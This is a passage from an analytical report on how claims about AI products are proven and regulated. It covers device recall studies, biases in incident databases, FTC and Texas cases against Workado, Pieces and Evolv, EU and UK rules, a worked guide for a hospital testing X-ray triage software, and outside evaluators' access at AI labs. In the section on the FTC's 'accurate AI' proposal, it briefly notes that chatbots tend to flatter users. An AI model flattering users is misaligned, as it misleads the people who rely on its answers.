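338 / (338 + 93) ≈ 78.4%

Most of the improvement thus came from finding cancers that would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early is valuable if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening results should help to settle this.

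The trial's researchers had been more cautious earlier. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first analysis covered 80,033 women, and screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052). The researchers reported this as evidence that detection had not declined, which was the strongest claim the data supported.

### The limits of comparing failures

The eight cases in this comparison were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often assurances with the same weaknesses turn out well. To measure that, researchers need a list of products that weren't chosen because they failed. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024.

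| Clinical study of performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Of the devices without a clinical study, 92% had no recall. They still made up 17 of the 30 recalled devices whose study status was known, so looking only at recalled devices could make an untested device seem likely to fail. Testing may still matter, since the recall rate was three times as high without a study as with one. But devices that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone, 12.1% against 2.1%. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical combined device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely.

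*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link among 950 devices, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Hardware, which the analysis did not adjust for, may explain part of the difference. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of whether a vendor's claims were sound, because a company that monitors its product closely may find more to recall.

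Databases of AI incidents cover many more products, but they collect failures too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that use triples, harm per use halves and journalists become twice as likely to report a harm. The database would then contain 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 times as many incidents, even though the product had become twice as safe per use.

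Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The 2024 entries described two such conversations, while the 2025 entries implied between about 10,000 and 110,000. Only six of the twelve 2025 entries were about individual people. The others reported safety tests or drew on broader statements, including one by OpenAI about its own users. A company that publishes its figures can therefore look much worse in such a database than one that doesn't.

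The databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone reports. This bias would favour Meta and OpenAI over Cruise, whose worst failure took less than ten seconds and was recorded on video.

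Companies do little to supply the missing information. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The study covers only companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, not every harm to the public. An omission therefore doesn't show that a company hid something it knew. But poor disclosure of bad news clearly extends beyond the eight cases.

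Hindsight is harder to correct for. Once a product has failed, an uneasy tester or a worried email looks like an obvious warning, and nobody counts the uneasy testers whose products worked well. A partial safeguard is to rely on documents written before the outcome was known and ask what a reasonable reader would have concluded at the time. Bejar's email to Zuckerberg passes this test because it stated a measured result and explained why the prevalence metric missed it. The title of an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", is not enough to pass, and the rest of the document is not public.

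Finally, lawsuits and official inquiries have opened only some companies' files. Idaho refused to explain a formula that cut disabled people's Medicaid assistance, calling it a trade secret, until a class action forced the state to disclose it. Raji and colleagues report that the formula's makers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors. Much of what is known about Meta and Cruise comes from internal messages that a court or an investigation made public. The evidence about Epic, LexisNexis and Waymo comes mostly from their own statements and from outside tests. Those sources can show that a company failed to test or tested the wrong thing, but they seldom reveal whether it knew its assurances were wrong.

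## What regulators require as proof

American advertising law prohibits a company from making a factual claim about a product without a reasonable basis, even if the company believes the claim and even if the claim turns out to be true. Investigators therefore don't have to establish what the company knew, as they would to prove that it lied. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the company has evidence for it, and that people would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the company had none.

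A vendor's evidence has to support every reasonable reading of its advertisement, including claims the advertisement only implies. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". If a lawyer could reasonably take that to mean that the cited cases support the answer, checking that the cases exist would not be enough.

Since 1984 the FTC has privately asked individual companies for the evidence they had before making a claim, and it rarely announces an inquiry before finishing it. Tests that a company runs later can't replace that evidence, but they can show that a gap in it didn't matter or persuade the agency to issue a narrower order.

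### Workado's AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program for detecting AI-written text. On its website, it advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had taken a free model from Hugging Face that two Norwegian students had made for an undergraduate thesis, and had not tested it on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted.

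Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that they trained this version on 20,000 research abstracts and that it classified 98.2% of test abstracts correctly. The test used about 3,000 abstracts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 97.7% to 98.7%. Workado's figure was therefore accurate for research abstracts. The students had also published free versions trained on Wikipedia text, so Workado could have made part of its training claim true by choosing one of those.

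The students had also tested the academic model on other kinds of writing and posted the results online. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI text. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it put the detector's accuracy at 53%. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*.

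This was too harsh, because 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI texts it correctly identified. Suppose both figures come from one test with 1,000 AI texts and 1,000 human ones. An accuracy of 74.5% means 1,490 correct answers out of 2,000. Of these, 532 were for AI texts, so the other 958 were for human ones.

| | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 532 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 468 | 958 |

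A coin toss would have flagged 500 of the AI texts and 500 of the human ones. The detector missed nearly half of the AI texts, but 93% of those it flagged were AI-written. That share would fall to 58% in a class where students had used AI for one essay in ten, so a teacher who trusted the detector would often accuse an honest student. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was still badly wrong for the text its customers submitted.

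### What the Workado order requires

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025 by a 3–0 vote. The *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes them. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have gathered and assessed the evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. For some claims the evidence must be scientific, so only tests, analyses, research or studies qualify.

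The evidence must also be good, plentiful and recent enough to support the claim when considered alongside everything else that is known. Workado could not have met this condition by citing the 98% result and ignoring the 74.5% that the same students had published. CyberScoop interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat its tests and update its software every time it makes a claim. The order's wording is less strict, since it allows an older test if experts would still rely on it. But a detector tested only on the output of old models would soon fail that standard, because newer models write differently.

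Workado must keep records of:

- how it ran each test and why it chose those methods and measures
- the test data, where they came from, and what it did to keep training examples out of them
- why the test data suit the ways people are expected to use the product
- its statistical analyses, including tables of right and wrong answers
- any evidence that casts doubt on a claim, including customers' complaints

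The most valuable record is the vendor's explanation of why the test data suit the product's use. Workado could not have convincingly justified testing on research abstracts, and Epic would have had trouble justifying the use of billing codes to test an early warning.

The order lasts 20 years and required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement. It included no fine, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

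The order does little to help customers check Workado's claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a summary of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision but doesn't contain one. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The agency declined, saying that the order was already adequate and that a company's evidence may include independent tests. Workado can still choose its own testers, and outsiders must rely on the FTC to inspect the results.

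### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that writes summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000, which equals 0.001%, for "severe" ones.

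By the rule of three, supporting that number takes 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error. One severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. Pieces had no shortage of summaries, having announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million, but someone has to compare each one in the sample with the patient's record. At five minutes each, an invented but modest figure, the work would take

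300,000 × 5 / 60 = 25,000 hours

or more than twelve years for one full-time reviewer. A claim of fewer than one severe error in 1,000 would require only 3,000 clean summaries and 250 hours. A company that can't afford the larger test can therefore still make an honest claim, though a less impressive one.

The company also has to define "severe error" before it starts counting. Doctors may disagree about whether leaving out an old allergy is severe, and the claimed rate is so low that a few such judgements determine whether the claim is true.

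The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were giving Pieces patient data in real time. Pieces settled in September 2024. It paid nothing, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), but it agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the products.

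Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* quotes Pieces as saying the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the rate was false. "Likely inaccurate" is a cautious finding, and the software may have been very good. But even if the true rate was one in 100,000, Pieces would have had no grounds to claim it if nobody had checked enough summaries to know.

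Texas used its general consumer-protection law, as have the states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* presents the settlement as a reminder that states don't need new legislation to regulate AI.

### How far enforcement has gone

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over deceptive AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The counts may differ because "AI washing", the lawyers' term for such claims, is loosely defined.

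Testing would not have helped in some of these cases because the product didn't exist. In the thirteenth case, the FTC alleges that CMG Media and two smaller firms sold "Active Listening" as an AI tool that picked up conversations from smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the agency, the companies had no such tool and were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

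Without a settlement, the FTC would have struggled to get that money. According to DLA Piper, the agency would first have had to win an administrative order and then sue again in federal court. This seriously weakens the substantiation rule, because a company that gains customers through an untested claim may lose only the right to repeat it, and so has little financial reason to test first.

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The original case alleged that Rytr had given others a tool for deceiving people, and the FTC decided that this theory was too broad. The reversal does little to weaken the substantiation rule, because the case wasn't about how well Rytr's software worked. The FTC used a narrower version of the theory against the two firms that worked with CMG, alleging that they had supplied CMG with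 deceptive marketing material.

Companies can also face a complaint at the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements. Fleischaker reports that the division has criticized companies for advertising AI features they haven't released, for demonstrations that show better results than the product can consistently deliver, and for productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. Its decisions aren't binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them.

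### The dispute over "accurate" AI

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend its rules from what companies say about AI systems to how they design them. The proposal carries out an executive order by President Trump. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the order directed the agency to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs".

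The FTC argues that AI companies lead people to expect the best output the technology can give, and that people rely on that output, mostly without checking it. A company that steers its system towards an undisclosed aim, such as an ideological one, may therefore deceive them. The agency concludes that state laws requiring such steering conflict with federal law, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example.

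Under the proposal, ordinary hallucinations would not count as deception. But Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a company could still break the law by understating how often its system makes mistakes, so the proposal would not excuse a claim like the one Pieces made.

Critics object that a chatbot has no neutral state for a developer to steer it away from. In ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. No test could show which list was best. The critics also point out that models tend to flatter users. A developer who trains this out might be correcting an inaccuracy or overriding what the user wants, and the proposal doesn't make clear which.

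In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled examples. The same is true of Workado's detector, since either a person or an AI wrote each test text. Individual facts in a chatbot's answer can also be right or wrong, but the three groups say the concept of accuracy makes no sense for the chatbot's behaviour as a whole. They also argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment. Few people would accept a federal agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning because the agency thought they put ideology before accuracy. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws raise free-speech problems but wants the agency to be restrained about its own powers.

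The FTC is right that a company can mislead people by hiding what it trained a model to do. If a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral after training it to favour one party, the ordinary ban on deception already applies. The proposal adds an implied promise of the "best" output, which companies often could not substantiate and the FTC often could not disprove. Under ZwillGen's more workable alternative, the agency would ask what a company claimed about its system and whether it had evidence for the claim.

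### Claims made to investors

In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began bringing cases against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI. Fleischaker reports that such misrepresentations are now a priority for the SEC's technology unit, and that investors filed several AI-washing lawsuits against public companies in 2026.

Investors who sue for fraud have to prove more than the FTC does. They must show that a statement was false or misleading and important to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. Showing that the company lacked evidence for the statement isn't enough. If Zillow had said its pricing models were improving without ever testing whether they were, an advertising regulator could have objected even if the statement was true, but investors would still have had to prove that it misled them.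 Investors who succeed can recover far more than the FTC usually does, as in Opendoor's $39 million settlement.

### Rules that require proof earlier

Advertising law applies to what a company says, so a company that makes no claims can sell an untested product. Other laws require evidence before a sale, restrict certain words, or make companies pay for the harm their products cause.

| Rule | What the company must do | When evidence matters |
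|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | Have a reasonable basis for factual claims | Before the claim |
| FDA device review | Show that the device is safe and effective, or comparable to one already on sale | Before sale |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test the system and declare its accuracy | Before sale |
| EU product liability | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | After harm |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Get authorization for self-driving vehicles and avoid confusing marketing | Before use as a self-driving vehicle |

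Medical device review is the oldest of these systems for AI products, but it often doesn't require a trial on patients. Most AI devices reach the American market because the FDA accepts that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. At least 218 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024 had no clinical study of their performance. FDA clearance is evidence that someone outside the company has reviewed its tests, but a hospital can't assume from clearance alone that the device will help patients.

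The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no minimum score that applies to all of them. The company must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions it gives buyers, and describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the accuracy. If this duty had applied to Epic's first sepsis model, Epic would have had to consider whether to warn hospitals that many high scores came after treatment had begun.

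The act lets companies assess their own compliance for most uses outside regulated products, so buyers get more information but not necessarily an independent test. Many products in the eight cases would also fall outside the high-risk rules. The category for justice, for example, covers AI that helps courts research the law, not tools sold to law firms. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

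The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software, including AI, as a product, are due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides how safe people were entitled to expect a product to be, it considers how the company presented it, so an exaggerated assurance can help an injured person's case. If a company fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise, which gives companies a good reason to keep test records. The rules cover injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but they would not help an investor like Li, whose losses were purely financial.

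Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the kind of marketing that a California judge found misleading in Tesla's case. The Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without supervision. Since the marketing only has to be likely to confuse, a company could not defend itself by arguing, as Tesla did in California, that nobody had produced a confused customer. Ministers can also reserve particular words and symbols for authorized self-driving vehicles. These offences take effect only once ministers bring them into force.

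The act also sets a higher safety standard than most companies' advertising does. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, whereas Cruise and Waymo compared their cars with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted. The act makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This offence is aimed at conduct that better testing before launch would not have prevented, such as Cruise's silence about the dragging.

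### The cost of waiting for proof

Strict proof takes time, and people may die while a useful system waits for approval. Waymo's figures imply that its taxis avoided roughly 841 injury crashes by June 2026, and keeping them off the road until Waymo had proved them safe would have lost that benefit. Waymo also could not have collected the proof, which took 275 million miles of driving on public roads. Regulators have a reason to err on the side of delay, because the victims of a dangerous product they approved can complain, but nobody can name the people a delayed product would have saved.

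This argument assumes that the system works, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. Suppose an alarm has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it will save 100 lives a year, and a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it will cost 50. If hospitals adopt it now and never find out which it is, the expected number of lives saved each year is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40

If they first spend a year on a test that gives a certain answer, they save nobody that year, but from then on they expect to save 0.6 × 100 = 60 a year, because they will use the alarm only if it is good. Over T years, testing first is better when

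60 × (T − 1) > 40 × T

which means when T is more than 3. But if the alarm already has a 90% chance of being good, adopting it now saves an expected 85 lives a year and testing first saves 90, so testing pays only if hospitals will use the alarm for more than 18 years. Strict proof is therefore worth the most when earlier evidence is weak and the product will be in use for a long time. The case for waiting is weaker still if hospitals would soon notice the harm without a formal test. They often don't, and Epic's customers used its first sepsis model for about three years before an independent validation appeared.

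Regulators can also allow limited use while the evidence comes in. In the Swedish mammography trial, about half of the women had AI-supported screening, so any benefit reached them during the trial. A city can let a company run a few driverless taxis, require it to report its mileage and every crash, and allow more taxis as the results improve. This exposes some people to an unproven system, so the company must report honestly and the regulator must be willing to stop the service. Cruise expanded in San Francisco under permits like these, then failed to tell the state that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

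The objection about delay is much weaker against the substantiation rule, because a company can sell its product while it gathers evidence, as long as it doesn't claim more than it knows. Pieces could have sold its summaries without promising fewer than one severe error in 100,000. The FTC also makes some allowance for useful products that are expensive to test, because it considers the benefits of a truthful claim and the cost of testing when it decides how much evidence is reasonable. A hospital might still turn down a life-saving product because the rule leaves its maker able to say little about it. But the maker can report what it has measured, including the number of cases and the uncertainty, and let the hospital decide whether that is enough.

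## What buyers should ask for

A hospital can judge a vendor's figure only if it knows what the figure measures. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, and 2,500 of them (5%) show something that needs treatment. A company offers it software that clears normal X-rays so that radiologists don't have to read them. In its brochure, the company calls the software "99% accurate".

### Rewriting the claim

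The hospital should first ask which errors the 99% covers. Sending a normal X-ray to a radiologist wastes a few minutes, but if the software clears an abnormal one, nobody looks at it. The brochure's figure could mean at least three things, which allow very different numbers of missed findings.

| What "99% accurate" could mean | Missed findings a year |
|---|---|
| 99% of abnormal X-rays go to a radiologist | 25 |
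| 99% of cleared X-rays are normal | 200, if the software clears 20,000 |
| The software sorts 99% of all X-rays correctly | Up to 500 |

The second meaning sounds strict, but 200 missed findings would be 8% of all the patients who need treatment.

The hospital then needs to know the threshold. Software that clears nothing makes no dangerous errors and saves no work, so an error rate means little without the share of X-rays cleared. It also matters whose X-rays the company tested. Accuracy varies between hospitals, as it did for Epic's sepsis model, and this hospital takes many X-rays with a portable machine at the bedside. After some negotiation, the company agrees to a claim that the hospital can test:

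*At a fixed threshold, on adults X-rayed at this hospital, the software clears at least 40% of X-rays, and fewer than 1% of those it clears show a finding that needs treatment.*

The claim still lacks a comparison. Radiologists miss things too, so the hospital should also find out how many findings its own staff miss.

### The silent trial

For three months the software sorts every chest X-ray, but the staff don't see its results and radiologists read everything as usual. The company may not change the software during the trial. The hospital then draws a random sample of the X-rays the software cleared, and two radiologists read them again, with a third to settle disagreements. The hospital mixes in some X-rays the software flagged, so the readers can't assume everything is normal.

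The sample size depends on how many errors the hospital will allow in the test. The table gives the number of cases needed for 95% confidence, and its first row follows from the rule of three. The last two columns give the chance that software with a lower true error rate would pass the 1% test.

| Errors allowed | Cases to show a rate under 1% | Cases to show a rate under 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
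|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 46% | 93% |

The smallest test takes little work, but good software that makes only one error in 500 would fail it nearly half the time, so the hospital chooses 630 cases. If two radiologists each read every case, at two minutes per reading, they need 42 hours in total.

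The hospital must choose the sample size before it sees any results. If it starts with 300 cases, extends to 474 after one error and to 630 after a second, software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Suppose the radiologists find two errors in the 630 cases. The software passes, and the best estimate is that it would miss about 63 findings a year, although the true number could be as high as 200. The hospital can also compare the software with its staff by checking how many of the roughly 625 abnormal X-rays it handles in three months were cleared by the software and how many were missed by the first radiologist. This comparison also requires second readings of some flagged X-rays, because otherwise nobody would find the first radiologist's errors on them.

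### Rare and severe failures

A feeding tube sometimes goes into a patient's lung instead of the stomach, and feeding through it can kill the patient. Suppose one X-ray in 2,000 shows a misplaced tube, or 25 a year at this hospital. If the software cleared all 25, they would make up 0.125% of the 20,000 cleared X-rays. A random sample of 630 cleared X-rays would include two or fewer of them about 95% of the time, so software that never recognized a misplaced tube could easily pass the trial.

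Collecting 300 X-rays of misplaced tubes as they arrive would take 12 years. The hospital instead searches its archive, finds 250 from the past decade and runs the software on them. It also tests the software on X-rays that are tilted or badly exposed, and on some from patients with pacemakers. Suppose the software clears nine of the 250 misplaced tubes. The hospital can then have a radiologist read every X-ray taken to check a tube, whatever the software's result. This rule is safer than another round of testing because it doesn't depend on the software's accuracy.

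A targeted test can't replace the random sample. Dangerous cases make up a much larger share of the test than of the hospital's normal caseload, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. It also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Larger random samples and reports from other customers are the main ways to find the others.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

The company may offer an outside laboratory's report in place of a trial. The hospital should find out who paid for the test, who set the pass mark and who edited the report. Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In 2021 it let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, test them.

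The public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3, and the scanner detected many types of gun every time. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that a private version gave it only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. The knife test had only 24 walkthroughs, so even a perfect result would have been consistent with missing one knife in nine.

IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, the documents show that Evolv paid for the test, devised its criteria and directly edited the report, while calling the work "fully independent". IPVM was already a critic of Evolv, which had refused to let it test the scanner, but its account rests on documents that Evolv and NCS4 wrote.

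Evolv influenced both the scoring and the text, and readers of the public report didn't know. This was a greater problem than the payment, which alone would not have made the test worthless. Someone has to pay for testing, and a laboratory can protect its independence by setting the method in advance and publishing whatever it finds.

A buyer should also check that the named tester did the test. In a February 2024 press release, Evolv listed a British government body, the National Protective Security Authority, among testers that had found the scanner highly effective. The BBC found that the authority doesn't do this type of testing, according to Silicon UK.

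Evolv has a reasonable argument for keeping some results private, because a list of weapons the scanner misses would help an attacker. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* offers the full report, under a confidentiality agreement, to security professionals responsible for using the scanner. Evolv also lists more recent tests, including one by a US Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025, and says authorized buyers can get those reports directly from the testers. Buyers should do so, because that makes it harder for the vendor to edit the reports.

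### The New York subway trial

In the summer of 2024 New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The police summed up the results in four sentences. They had made 2,749 scans with 118 false alarms, or 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. CBS News reports that the police also recovered 12 knives. If every knife came from an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were right:

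12 / (12 + 118) ≈ 9%

At an entrance with 10,000 riders a day, the same rate would produce about 430 false alarms daily.

The trial doesn't show how many weapons the scanners missed, because the published figures don't cover weapons on people who set off no alarm. It also can't show whether the scanners detect guns, since nobody knows whether any of the scanned riders had one. To measure detection, the police needed to have officers carry test weapons through the scanners at random times. The statement also left out how long each scan took, how many officers the machines needed and how many riders refused. Without those figures, the city couldn't compare the scanners with metal detectors or ordinary bag searches.

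### The FTC's order on Evolv

In November 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Evolv. The agency alleged that the company had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms and how its scanners compare with metal detectors.

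Evolv also had to tell certain schools that they could cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the offer covered contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and NBC Chicago reports that districts had 60 days to decide. Holyoak (2024), one of the FTC's commissioners, supported the complaint but objected to letting schools cancel. Schools that had signed outside those dates, and other customers such as stadiums, got no such offer. Buyers who want a right to cancel should therefore have it written into the contract.

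### Outside access at AI laboratories

A chatbot buyer can test its answers but can't inspect how the developer trains and monitors it, so the buyer depends on outsiders the developer lets in to check claims about training and monitoring. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements differ in ways that affect how much the public will learn.

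| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
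| Other limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can the assessor disclose the effect of these limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the Anthropic terms. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's terms are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

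OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but a buyer would want a fixed limit on it.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose earlier in development. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them, but customers won't.

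OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved employees. By December, Apollo's head of research was saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In response to the earlier criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

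Anthropic's written terms are better because they give METR wider access and drop the veto the company held over an earlier review. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

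Readers of the METR assessment therefore have to trust METR instead of checking its evidence. That is still better than trusting the vendor, because METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access to their models. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

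The access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private wording. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was close to the company's best estimate but left out its doubt, which outsiders could not have discovered without seeing the private report.

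The hospital can't send six people to work inside its supplier, but it can ask the same questions about any outside report the supplier offers: what the testers could see, who could cut or delay the text, and whether any cuts affected the conclusions.

### Contract terms

The trial covered one version of the X-ray software over one three-month period. The contract has to deal with what happens afterwards.

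- **Updates:** The company gives 30 days' notice of any change that could affect which X-rays the software clears. The hospital can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.
- **Retesting:** The hospital can run both versions on the same X-rays, using automated queries if it wants. It never gives the company its archive of misplaced tubes, because the company could train the software on them and make the test useless.
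- **Incidents:** The company reports any serious miss at any of its customers within three days of learning about it.
- **Publication:** The hospital can publish its results. The company has 30 days to comment but can't veto or edit them.
- **Switching off:** Radiologists reread 100 randomly chosen cleared X-rays each month. If they find three or more missed findings, the software stops clearing X-rays until the company has found the cause. If it can't do so within 60 days, the hospital can leave without a penalty.

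The vendor will object to some of this. An urgent security fix can't wait 30 days, so the contract should allow the vendor to install one immediately and explain it afterwards. A vendor with hundreds of customers can't maintain every old version indefinitely, so six months might be a fair limit.

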